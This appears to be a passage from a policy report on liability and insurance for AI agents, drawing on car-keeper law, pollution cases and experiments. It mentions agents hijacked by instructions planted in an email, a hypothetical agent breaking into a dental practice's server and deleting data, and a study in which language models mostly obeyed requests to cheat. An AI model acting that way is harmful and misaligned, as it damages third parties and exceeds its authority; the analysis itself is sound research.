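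The Bundestag voted in July to change this, and the upper house approved the law in September. Rental firms will have to pay when the victim cannot hold the rider to account, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Strengere Haftungsregeln bei E-Scooter-Unfällen für Vermieterfirmen* (2026). Hesse (2026) reports in *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* that scooters will in principle fall under the same rules as other motor vehicles.

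The scooters had three of the four things in the table and lacked only the liability rule. Registering AI agents and insuring their operators would leave the same gap if operators were liable only for proven carelessness. The American and German decisions are also more consistent than they seem. A car renter has shown a licence and a credit card and usually can't walk away from a wrecked car, so the victim can sue someone other than the owner. Someone who rents a scooter for ten minutes can be gone before the police arrive, and agents are more like scooters in this respect.

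### Stolen cars

If someone uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, § 7 of the German act makes that person liable in the keeper's place. The keeper also remains liable if his fault made the use possible, for example because he left the key in the door. The exception does not apply if the keeper employs the user to drive or has handed him the vehicle, so a firm is liable even when its driver makes a trip it had forbidden.

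Austria has a parallel rule, and its Supreme Court (OGH) has settled many of the details. The OGH (1978) required keepers to take the strictest care to prevent unauthorised use. Under OGH (1974), the victim must prove the keeper's fault, but only has to show facts that would ordinarily point to it. The keeper then has to prove what he did to prevent the theft. A keeper who culpably created favourable conditions for the theft is liable jointly with the thief (OGH 1996).

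American courts have split over whether owners are liable for a thief's driving when the key was left in the vehicle. In Ross v. Hartman (1943), a truck driver in Washington left his employer's truck in an alley with the key in it, which broke a city ordinance. Somebody drove it away and ran over the plaintiff, and a federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. In Richards v. Stanley (1954), California's Supreme Court refused to hold a car owner liable for similar carelessness, because it found no general duty to protect strangers from a thief's driving. Thirty years later the same court allowed an exception for special circumstances, in a case where someone had left a heavy truck unlocked overnight in a high-crime area with the key inside.

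The equivalent of theft for an AI agent is a takeover by an outsider, who might steal the login to the shop owner's account or plant instructions in a supplier's email that the agent then follows. Under the German rule, the attacker would replace the bicycle shop as defendant unless the shop's carelessness had made the takeover possible. Attackers are hard to find, so the dental practice's claim would usually depend on proving the shop's fault. The Austrian division of proof would help the practice a great deal, because it could point to the mailbox full of passwords and the shop would then have to show what it had done to protect the agent.

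A rule that excuses vehicle keepers from liability for what a thief does if they locked the car properly rewards precaution. If keepers were liable in every case, locking the car would not reduce what they owe for a theft that happened despite the lock. Applied to AI agents, the rule would also give principals a reason to claim that somebody hijacked their agent, and a principal who controls the logs may be the only person able to prove or disprove that.

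No one was controlling the agent in the dental practice case when it broke into the server. The case is therefore closer to a van that rolls downhill after its handbrake fails than to a stolen van. With no unauthorised driver to be liable in the keeper's place, the keeper of the rolling van is liable under § 7.

### Whether liability makes drivers more careful

The best-known evidence comes from American insurance law. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927. By 1975, 22 states required it, and by 1997, 45 did. Sixteen states had also adopted no-fault systems by 1975, under which drivers claim for their injuries from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only above a certain threshold. Because states changed their laws in different years, researchers can compare those that had made a change with those that had not.

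Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, measured these effects in all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They controlled for differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income, crime and the age of the population. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, which made the effects of the two laws hard to separate in earlier research. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used separate samples to measure the effect of each law.

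Cohen and Dehejia found that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. The increase was larger where the law made suing harder. This is good evidence that people take less care when they expect to pay less, even when carelessness can kill them. But when they looked only at the four years around each change, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and earlier studies of no-fault laws had disagreed with one another.

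The results for compulsory insurance agree with the economic model, in which insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe that care. Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each percentage point of drivers whom the laws pushed into buying insurance raised deaths by about 2%. They used the laws as an instrumental variable, a source of change in insurance that presumably affected deaths only through insurance. The estimate is weaker than the one for no-fault laws, since compulsory insurance by itself had no clear effect on deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that newly insured drivers became less careful, while people who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, became more careful.

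*On the Road Again* found a similar pattern in state data from 1982 to 2006, in which higher minimum levels of insurance went with higher rates of traffic deaths. Insurance pays victims, so neither study is an argument against it. If lawmakers require operators of AI agents to insure, though, both studies are a reason to tie premiums to how well operators supervise their agents.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that checking insurance when an owner registered a car cut the share of uninsured drivers by a further 1.7 percentage points, while checking it after an accident made no significant difference. Checking that an agent is insured before it starts work would probably do more to enforce such a requirement than asking afterwards, when an uninsured operator has already decided to take the risk.

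These estimates show what happens when drivers bear more or less of the cost of their own driving, and none isolates the effect of owner liability. The claim about AI agents concerns people who are not at the controls and who take care by choosing, restricting and supervising the agent. The Graves Amendment could provide a closer test because in 2005 it ended owner liability for rental firms in states such as New York and Florida and changed nothing in states that never had it. Researchers could compare how strictly rental firms screened customers, and how often rented cars crashed, before and after the change.

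### Drivers who flee

The model of concealment predicts that people will sometimes hide when being identified is expensive. Many drivers flee after crashes, even with plates, registries and insurance. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that the United States had about 737,000 hit-and-run crashes in 2015, more than a tenth of all crashes police recorded.

Penalties can make this worse if they are harsher for drivers who stay than for drivers who flee. In 2012 a driver killed the cyclist Aaron Cohen in Miami and left the scene. Under Florida law at the time, a drunk driver who killed someone faced a mandatory minimum of four years in prison but could avoid it by fleeing and sobering up before the police found him. In 2014 the legislature set the same four-year minimum for leaving a fatal crash. The model supports this kind of penalty because it punishes the act of hiding.

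Reducing the risks of being identified can also encourage drivers to stay at the scene of a crash. In 2015 California began issuing driving licences to immigrants without legal status, more than 600,000 of them in the first year. Before that, an unlicensed driver who waited for the police risked losing the car and perhaps being deported. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, 2017) compared counties where the law affected more people with counties where it affected fewer. It found that the law reduced hit-and-run crashes by 7 to 10% and had no detectable effect on the total number of crashes.

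*Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) studied fourteen states and the District of Columbia, which had passed laws allowing these licenses. Liability insurance coverage rose by about 1%. The number of claims also rose, but the abstract doesn't include the amount. In California, the paper found more collisions after the law, which conflicts with the 2017 result, though some of the increase might be crashes that drivers previously would not have reported. It found no change in deaths.

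The California result is probably the most useful traffic finding on traceability. The law left drivers' liability for a crash unchanged but reduced what they lost by being identified, and fewer of them fled. This suggests that lawmakers who want operators of AI agents to identify themselves should consider everything an operator loses by doing so, including fines for minor breaches and the cost of defending lawsuits the operator would win.

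Owner liability can also give people a reason to make their vehicles harder to trace. New York City sends speed-camera fines to the registered owner, whoever was driving. Officials there have since had to deal with many covered and counterfeit plates, which people use to avoid the fines and road tolls. Because owner-based fines are easy to enforce when the plate is genuine, they make false plates more valuable.

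For a traffic offence, Germany fines only the person who committed it. A paper from the Bundestag's research service explains that authorities often can't find out who parked a car illegally, so the keeper may have to pay the costs of the proceedings instead. If an unknown driver commits a more serious offence, the authority can order the keeper to log who drives the car from then on. The plate identifies only the keeper, so the authority relies on the keeper to identify the driver. Similarly, an agent's registration wouldn't show who gave it a particular instruction if several employees could instruct it.

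### What carries over to agents

The legal concepts transfer fairly well to AI agents. The definition of a keeper, someone who uses a thing at their own expense and controls its use, describes the owner of the bicycle shop better than it describes the developer of the model. German law also covers machines that work in combination. If a van pulling a trailer hurts someone, the keepers of both are liable to the victim for the whole loss, up to the caps. The van's keeper normally bears the loss in the end, unless the trailer made the danger worse. A similar rule could apply when the shop's agent passes work to another company's agent, so the dental practice would not have to work out which agent had deleted the folder.

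Germany's rules for driverless vehicles, added in 2021, are the closest thing in traffic law to a rule for autonomous agents. The 20 km/h exemption from keeper liability does not cover a vehicle that is driving itself, and the caps on damages are twice as high. But the act keeps these vehicles under control through direct duties rather than liability, and the authorities enforce those duties by refusing permission to drive. A named person must be able to switch the vehicle off at any time, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop if the radio link fails. The keeper must record the vehicle's position, its software version and the commands it receives from outside, and must give victims the records they need for a claim. The manufacturer must build the vehicle so that the keeper can do this.

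Interface draws on Britain's version, under which an insurer pays the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whichever company could best have prevented the accident. It suggests following the same pattern with logs and identifiers for AI agents, but notes that vehicles, unlike agents, have a physical body and perform a narrower range of tasks.

That difference affects almost every row of the table above. A van is in one place at a time and has to be there to do damage. Strangers who know nothing about the shop can read its plate. The police can stop it on state-owned roads, and it is valuable enough for a court to seize. The agent that entered the dental practice's server left only an internet address, and nobody could have stopped it on the way to check whose it was.

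Copying makes a stolen registration number harder to detect. If two vans with the same plate are seen in Munich and Hamburg at the same moment, one of the plates must be false, but fifty copies of the shop's agent could all legitimately carry the same number. The number could still identify the principal, which is all a victim needs, but only if every copy carried it and the principal could not remove it. Copying also makes liability caps matter more. German law caps the keeper's liability for each event. A van seldom causes more than one event in a night, but fifty copies could make the same mistake on fifty servers, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that was one event or fifty.

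Hiding is also harder for someone driving a van, who has to obtain a false plate, risk prison, and drive past witnesses and cameras, while the operator of an agent may only need an account in someone else's name.

In one respect, the evidence from cars may understate how much liability could encourage care with AI agents. Drivers already have a strong reason to be careful, because a crash can injure them, and before their study Cohen and Dehejia thought this might leave little for liability to add. The owner of the bicycle shop is asleep while the agent works and faces no physical danger from its mistakes. Apart from conscience and reputation, the prospect of paying damages may be the owner's only reason to check what the agent does to strangers.

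## Evidence from industries whose firms cannot pay for the harm they cause

Vehicle owners can usually pay for the harm their cars do because the law makes them buy insurance. Many chemical companies and oil drillers, by contrast, have been liable for pollution without having to show in advance that they could pay for it, and some were far too small to pay. American lawmakers and courts have changed the rules for such firms several times, so economists can study how the firms responded.

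In 1973 Allied Chemical handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences was to buy its raw materials from Allied and sell the pesticide back. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) retell the case and ask how common such arrangements are.

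### Whether hazardous work moves to small firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied how firms respond to liability for diseases that appear many years after workers are exposed to a dangerous substance. The damages can be enormous, but the delay gives a firm years to move the dangerous work to a separate company with few assets. American law began to hold firms strictly liable for these diseases in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins looked at whether small corporations then multiplied in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

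That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause, since much else changed in those thirteen years, including workplace safety rules that were lighter for small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins also inferred from the number of new firms that large companies were shedding dangerous work, which is weaker evidence than observing the transfers directly.

Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites, holds polluters strictly liable, but most states have their own laws for the sites it doesn't cover. In 1987, 27 states applied strict liability to these sites, and by 1995, 40 did. The rest required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin compared the number of people injured in chemical spills under each rule over those years.

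Alberini and Austin found that strict liability roughly halved injuries once they modelled states' decisions to adopt it. Without that step, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states, and still about 40% more after allowing for fixed differences between states. Strict liability looked harmful in these estimates because the states with the worst spills were also the most likely to adopt it.

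The halving depends heavily on that model, which uses a state's past spills and injuries to predict whether it adopted strict liability. Past spills probably also predict later spills directly, which would bias the correction. A simpler check shows a smaller drop, with injuries falling by about 10% over five years in states that already had strict liability.

The pattern by plant size is more relevant to agents. Spill injuries rose with the number of larger plants under negligence, but with the number of small plants under strict liability, where 1% more small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries. Large firms may have become more careful, moved their riskiest work to small firms, or both. However, "small" means fewer than twenty employees, and a plant that size may belong to a very rich company.

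Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents waiting to happen*, the published version of the paper, add that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability. This is in some tension with Ringleb and Wiggins. Existing small firms may instead have specialised in riskier work. The pattern also isn't universal. In Alberini and Austin's *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, the liability rule made no difference to the number of halogenated solvent spills.

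### When parent companies stop being liable

A company can keep dangerous work within its corporate group and still limit its liability by giving the work to a subsidiary, since a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Superfund made an exception for a parent that counted as an "operator" of the subsidiary's polluted site. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about what that meant. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In others, a victim had to show an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud.

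In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the two broad tests. A parent company is now liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, monitoring its performance and approving its budget don't count as running it.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling shrank parents' liability with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. They did this among plants with the same parent and among plants that emitted the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the affected plants put 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They didn't produce more, but they made 15 to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent would otherwise have been most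 likely to have to pay.

Plants with no parent company polluted no more than before, so a regional change unrelated to the ruling is an unlikely explanation. The main weakness of the data is that plants report their own emissions, although an EPA audit found the reported figures within 3% of surveyors' estimates in most industries. Akey and Appel also found that subsidiaries became more likely to have poor credit scores. A parent that no longer pays for its subsidiary's failure has less reason to keep it solvent.

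Of the industrial studies, this one gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, and the effect is moderate. Other laws still regulated waste at working plants, and most subsidiaries could pay for some of the harm themselves. An agent's owner may face neither constraint. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, 39% more toxic emissions for each extra layer of companies in a corporate group, but this is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may build more layers.

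### The Texas bond rule

An operator has to plug an oil or gas well at the end of its life to stop it leaking. Plugging earns nothing, so an operator with few assets has a reason to abandon the well instead. The Hamilton Project (2023) notes that most natural gas producers are small or medium-sized companies, and that bankruptcy law therefore makes lawsuits a weaker deterrent in that industry than in many others.

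The usual remedy is a bond. An insurer or bank promises to pay the state if the operator leaves a mess, and charges the operator a premium. Texas passed a law in June 2001 that extended its bond requirement to all operators. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Regulators had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule began to apply to them.

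*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timing to compare firms before and after the rule applied to them. In the year it took effect, the share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Nearly all the additional firms that left were small. Among the smallest fifth, which each earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas, 28% left, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in both years. Small firms that stayed cut production by about 5%.

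Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and well blowouts by 69%.

Boomhower's online appendix notes that the blowout records don't reliably identify the operator, so they can't show that small firms caused the improvement. It also reports that the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51% when Louisiana, where the Texas law didn't apply, was used as a comparison. The estimates for violations and blowouts date the change from the law's passage, months before any firm had to comply, though firms may have prepared early. Other Texas rule changes of the period were mostly procedural and seem unlikely to explain the fall.

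Insurers priced bonds by the operator's ability to pay and its safety record, according to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019). The small drillers with the worst environmental records left, and production moved to larger firms that followed the rules. Part of the improvement under the rule therefore came from a change in which firms were drilling.

The rule also ended some production whose cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. The model predicts a similar result for an agent worth $8,000 that costs $11,000 a year to supervise and insure. But Boomhower warns that bonds can shut out firms that should stay in business. Insurers charge for assessing each customer, so a small operator may pay much more than its expected harm.

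Bonds can also be too small to have much effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in 2019 that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 a well. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, compares that with a low-end cleanup cost of $35,000 a well. And a bond requirement doesn't always stop wells from ending up with owners who can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells tend to pass to low-value firms and are less likely to be plugged after a transfer.

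### Where the parallel with agents is weak

A large retailer that wants an agent to collect competitors' prices by whatever means work could pay a company with $500 in the bank to run it. This has the same structure as Allied Chemical's arrangement with Life Sciences, but it needs no factory, workers or trucks of raw material. The industrial studies therefore probably understate how easily principals could move risky agents into companies with almost no assets.

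This evidence applies less well to a person who runs an agent in his own name. If the bicycle shop isn't a company, its owner is personally liable and could lose his savings and perhaps his house, and that fear may make him more careful than a calculation of average costs implies. Chemical companies also have lawyers who read Supreme Court decisions. A shopkeeper who has never thought about liability for software will respond neither to the liability nor to the limit on what he could lose.

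A plant with five employees usually stores fewer chemicals than one with five hundred, so the firms least able to pay for harm also tend to be able to do less of it. This doesn't hold for AI agents, because a bicycle shop can rent the same model as a bank, and its agent can reach the same hospital server.

The Texas result depended on inspectors being able to find the wells, which don't move, and on the state knowing who held each licence. It also depended on the state refusing to renew the licence of a driller without a bond. AI agents can move, and nobody needs a licence to run one. Unless some host or payment company checks for a bond, the operators who obey the rule will pay for one and the rest will keep running their agents without it.

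The studies provide little evidence about hiding, because firms with factories and wells are hard to hide. The nearest evidence concerns used oil. Alberini and Austin cite the economist Hilary Sigman, who found more illegal dumping in states that required firms to recycle it. By making lawful disposal more expensive, the requirement may have driven some firms to dump oil at night. But Alberini and Austin point out that the states may equally have passed the requirement because they already had a dumping problem.

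### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Compulsory insurance would be the closest equivalent of the Texas rule, but it depends on insurers being willing to sell the policies. So far they have put more effort into avoiding AI losses than into covering them.

In 2025 Berkley, an American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the managers of other people's money. It excludes claims arising from the use or development of AI, or from a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was made by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for many American insurers, added three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover ordinary accidents to outsiders. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI.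 *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, gives a definition that includes any trained model that can produce text or code, so it would cover the models behind today's agents.

These exclusions may change little for the dental practice, because standard general liability policies already do not count electronic data as property. They matter more for agents that operate machinery or give dangerous instructions.

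It isn't clear how many insurers use Verisk's AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, didn't know when interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). He defended them, saying that without an exclusion an insurer might refuse the customer altogether. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected most kinds of policy to soon include some AI exclusion, though she thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead. The law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common than new cover for AI risks.

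Insurance policies that don't mention AI may still pay for AI losses. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies don't mention it, which leaves room for disputes over claims.

Silent cover helps victims, but it weakens a company's reason to supervise its agent, as does any insurance whose price doesn't depend on supervision. An exclusion restores that reason if the company has the assets to pay for the harm. The bicycle shop has too few, so an exclusion gives it little more reason to supervise its agent and removes the hospital's best chance of being paid.

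Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for agents. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), it covers the business's own losses and claims by outsiders when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, escapes its established controls or is manipulated by outsiders. That would seem to include a break-in by a price-list agent. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved the terms and that state guarantee funds won't pay if the insurer fails. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents the policy as a response to the gaps that the exclusions are opening.

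Whether the policy makes small firms more careful depends on whether Cowbell charges them more, or turns them away, when their controls are poor.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to address this directly, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. Such an insurer can see how much care its customers take and provides some of that care itself. If Harbor can monitor thousands of agents for much less than $6,000 each, even small firms might find supervision worth buying. In return, customers would let Harbor see much of their business.

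Neither product shows that a broad market exists. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers and so gains if they want more of it, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She adds in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have no AI-specific policy. Insurers also have few claims from which to set prices. AI lawsuits rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, but the insurance broker Gallagher found that the largest categories were patents, copyright and privacy. Those cases provide almost no evidence of how often an agent damages a stranger's server.

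### When nobody will sell the cover

Pollution insurance shows how quickly an insurance market can shrink. A few American insurers offered it when Congress passed Superfund in 1980. By 1983 at least a dozen did, and more than forty had formed a pool to spread the largest losses. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* reports that by the end of 1984 London's reinsurers had withdrawn and about eight pollution insurers remained in the world. Only two would cover a chemical plant, and most of the others insured places like petrol stations and dry cleaners.

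If the law had required every chemical plant to insure, that collapse would have closed most of them. A duty to insure is in effect a ban when nobody sells the cover. A ban might be right for some agents, since a risk that no insurer will accept at any price may be one that nobody should take. But insurers also refuse risks that they can't yet measure, and agents are so new that this seems the more likely reason at present. The ban would also stop the wrong people, since an owner who looks for cover, finds none and switches off his agent was probably more careful than one who never looked.

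Lawmakers could begin by requiring a small amount of coverage that insurers are willing to provide and raise it as claims accumulate, or have the state insure the rest. A small requirement would leave agents with as little coverage as the wells on federal land, and a state insurer that charged everyone the same would give nobody a reason to supervise their agents.

### Deposits and staked collateral

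A deposit needs no insurer, since the owner's own money is at stake, but it is the most expensive remedy for a small principal. If raising money costs 10% a year, the $400,000 deposit in the hospital example costs $40,000 a year, for an agent worth $8,000.

A single deposit also must not cover too many agents. If $400,000 covers fifty copies of an agent and one copy does a million dollars of damage, the whole deposit is spent and the other forty-nine keep running with no money at stake. A workable scheme would have to suspend those forty-nine until the owner replaced the deposit.

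*The Agent Economy* proposes cryptocurrency deposits that grow when an agent's record is poor. A program on a blockchain could hold the deposit and seize it automatically if a condition failed. This works well when two agents agree on a condition that software can check, such as whether one of them finished a calculation. A break-in at a dentist's server happens outside the blockchain, and *The Agent Economy* treats the general problem of proving such events to a blockchain as unsolved. Until that changes, a deposit scheme needs an arbitrator whom strangers harmed by an agent can reach, and the arbitrator needs evidence of which agent caused the harm.

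The same proposal would let an agent without money stake its reputation instead. Losing that reputation hurts an owner who wants to keep using it, but does not compensate the victim. The proposal would also let an agent create its own identity as soon as it starts, so an owner whose agent had lost its reputation could start over with a new identity. To prevent this, newcomers would have to stake at least as much money as agents with bad records, which would be hard on honest newcomers like the bicycle shop.

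### Reaching past the user

The last remedy is to make a richer party pay. The Bestfoods study supports it, because subsidiaries polluted more once the law stopped holding their parent companies liable. Shareholders evidently valued the protection, since the shares of parents with the most affected plants rose about 1% relative to others around the time the Court heard the case.

For agents, the richer party might be the parent of the company that runs the agent, or the business that pays that company for the work. Under a rule like the one in Bestfoods, the retailer could escape liability by setting up a subsidiary to run its price-collecting agent and staying out of the daily operation. Staying out would not protect it under the older test, where the power to control was enough for liability. It could escape only by giving up that power, which few companies would do with an agent they rely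 on.

Wide liability can make lawsuits expensive. Superfund claims involve nearly a dozen defendants on average, and a victim who has lost several thousand dollars can't afford a case like that. Parties who might have to pay for harm done by a stranger's agent will also try to avoid small customers, much as they would if the law required insurance.

There is not always a richer party to hold liable. The bicycle shop has no parent company, and the owner installed free software himself. That leaves the model's supplier and its host, and if the owner runs an open-weight model on the office computer, there is no one else to hold liable.

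## Laboratory experiments on liability and delegation

Researchers who study chemical plants and oil wells rarely see how much care a firm takes, and mostly infer it from spills and abandoned wells. In a laboratory they can record every decision about care and change the liability rule while keeping everything else the same, although an accident there costs someone a few euros at most.

### Spending on care

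Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) ran the first experiment of this kind in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*. Participants chose among many levels of care over 35 rounds. The economic model predicts the same level of care under negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, participants steadily met the legal standard when it was at or near the best level of care, but under strict liability they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones.

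A likely reason is that participants learned from the negligence standard how much to spend, but had to work it out themselves under strict liability. The bicycle shop's owner would have to work it out under either rule, since no court has yet said how much supervision a small shop's agent needs. Accidents in the experiment also cost the injurer money but hurt nobody else.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, added real victims. Their 192 students in Jena first did sums for five minutes, and the 180 who did best each earned 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In each of five rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Paying one token cut that chance to 1%. The students then played five more rounds with a new partner.

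Prevention saved the victim at least 1.2 tokens on average, more than it cost. A participant who cared only about money would never pay for it without liability and would always pay under either liability rule.

| Rule | Predicted share of decisions to pay for prevention | Observed share | Participants who (almost) never paid | Participants who (almost) always paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 27% | 20% |
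| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 8% | 37% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 10% | 43% |

Liability therefore increased care, but by 16 to 20 percentage points instead of 100. The small difference between the two rules could be chance. Without liability, participants who described themselves as selfish paid for prevention less often than the others. This gap disappeared under either rule, so liability seems to have worked mainly on the selfish participants.

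In half the sessions the victim had 50 tokens, more than any injurer could repay. This made no significant difference to care. Under strict liability, participants paid for prevention 64% of the time, compared with 68% when they could cover the whole loss. This result is weak evidence that strict liability works on principals with few assets, because the model predicts that in this experiment it should stop working only when the injurer has fewer than 25 tokens, and nobody had fewer than 35. The bicycle shop owns a tenth of what its agent could destroy at a hospital, which would correspond to five tokens.

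In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, Jacob, Lambert and Garcia had participants play two firms that jointly cause a harm and may be unable to pay their shares. They found that insolvency led to too little care, and that the better way of dividing liability depended on the firms' relative solvency.

### Who gets the money, and how often the law applies

The model leaves out who receives a payment. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) tested whether this matters in an experiment with 308 participants in Bonn. Injurers could spend up to 240 points to lower the chance of an accident from 100% to as little as 20%. An accident cost the victim 300 points, and the injurer then paid 270 points to the victim, 270 points to a charity, or nothing.

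Someone interested only in money would spend 45 points on care whether the payment went to the victim or to charity. Injurers actually spent about 25% more when it went to the victim than when it went to charity, and more in both cases than when they owed nothing. This favours damages over fines as a way of making principals careful, although the victim in the laboratory was another student in the same session, and an agent's victim may be a company the owner has never heard of. Baumann and colleagues also cite an experiment on lying in which fines seemed to deter better than compensation once participants played repeatedly.

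*Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) came closer to the problem of tracing. Participants in groups of four could take an action that cost the other three 4 tokens each. The action earned the person who took it between 8 and 16 tokens more than the harmless alternative, so the gain sometimes exceeded the total harm of 12. In some sessions, the liability rule applied only half the time. The expected payment was then 6 tokens, less than the smallest gain, so a selfish participant would have taken the harmful action anyway.

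The groups did considerably better with liability than with no law, even when liability was at half strength. Under weak enforcement, strict liability prevented more of the wasteful harm than negligence did, but it also discouraged actions whose gains exceeded the harm. Deffains and colleagues conclude that, apart from the effect of what people expect to pay, liability makes them give more weight to other people's losses. They add that it can make it possible to identify who is responsible for an otherwise anonymous act, which exposes that person to disapproval.

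This result is more encouraging than what the model predicts for principals whom victims trace only half the time. But the experimenters fixed the odds of being traced, so no participant could pay to become harder to find.

### Making a manager share the penalty

*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) tests liability for a wrong that someone else helps to commit. Wu and Bayer put 248 people in Adelaide into teams of a contestant and a manager, who split any prize two to one. Both said whether the team should cheat, and a computer carried out one of the two choices at random. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort, and an audit caught it a quarter of the time.

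When the contestant paid the whole fine, managers chose to cheat 80% of the time. When managers had to pay a third of it, they chose to cheat 56% of the time if the fine was high and 62% if it was lower. Contestants, who now paid less, cheated more. Total cheating fell from 61% to 53% with the high fine and did not change with the lower one, although the model had predicted that it would rise.

The managers' response supports the idea that people who profit from someone else's wrongdoing restrain it when they have to pay for it. The contestants are comparable to a contractor who sets up an agent for the bicycle shop, but not to the agent itself, because software pays no fines. If the law moved part of the contractor's liability to the shop's owner, the owner would have more reason to supervise the agent and the contractor would have less.

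### Handing a dishonest task to a machine

People who delegate a task can also choose how much to say about the way it gets done. In a paper published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how this affects honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a higher number than they had rolled paid more. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported their own rolls. The rest passed the job to a program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

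- They told it which number to report for each possible roll. About 75% of these participants were honest, compared with 95% of those who reported their own rolls.
- They picked one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, ranging from accurate to always six. About 50% were honest.
- They turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% were honest.

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest cheating makes people feel. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can cheat without admitting to lying, which they would have to do if they wrote "if I roll a one, report a six."

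In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do for today's agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, whether they were instructing a person or a machine. So the effect comes more from a control that lets people ask for a result without mentioning the method than from using a machine. A written instruction that states only a goal can have the same effect.

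The bigger difference was in how often agents obeyed requests to cheat. The four language models tested, from 2023 and 2024, mostly complied when asked to cheat fully, and three of them did so 98% of the time. Human agents usually refused, although complying would have earned them more. Across this task and another about declaring income for tax, people carried out only 25 to 40% of such requests. The models carried out about 60% of them in the tax task. Warnings made the models comply less often. The most effective warning forbade the specific form of cheating and appeared alongside the user's instructions.

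These results give principals two reasons to keep their instructions vague, since they can keep a clear conscience and still get the profitable result. Some legal rules, such as the scheme in *Acting with AI*, would give them another financial reason. Strict liability would not, because the owner pays regardless of the instructions. Negligence would not either, if courts treated an open-ended goal as careless.

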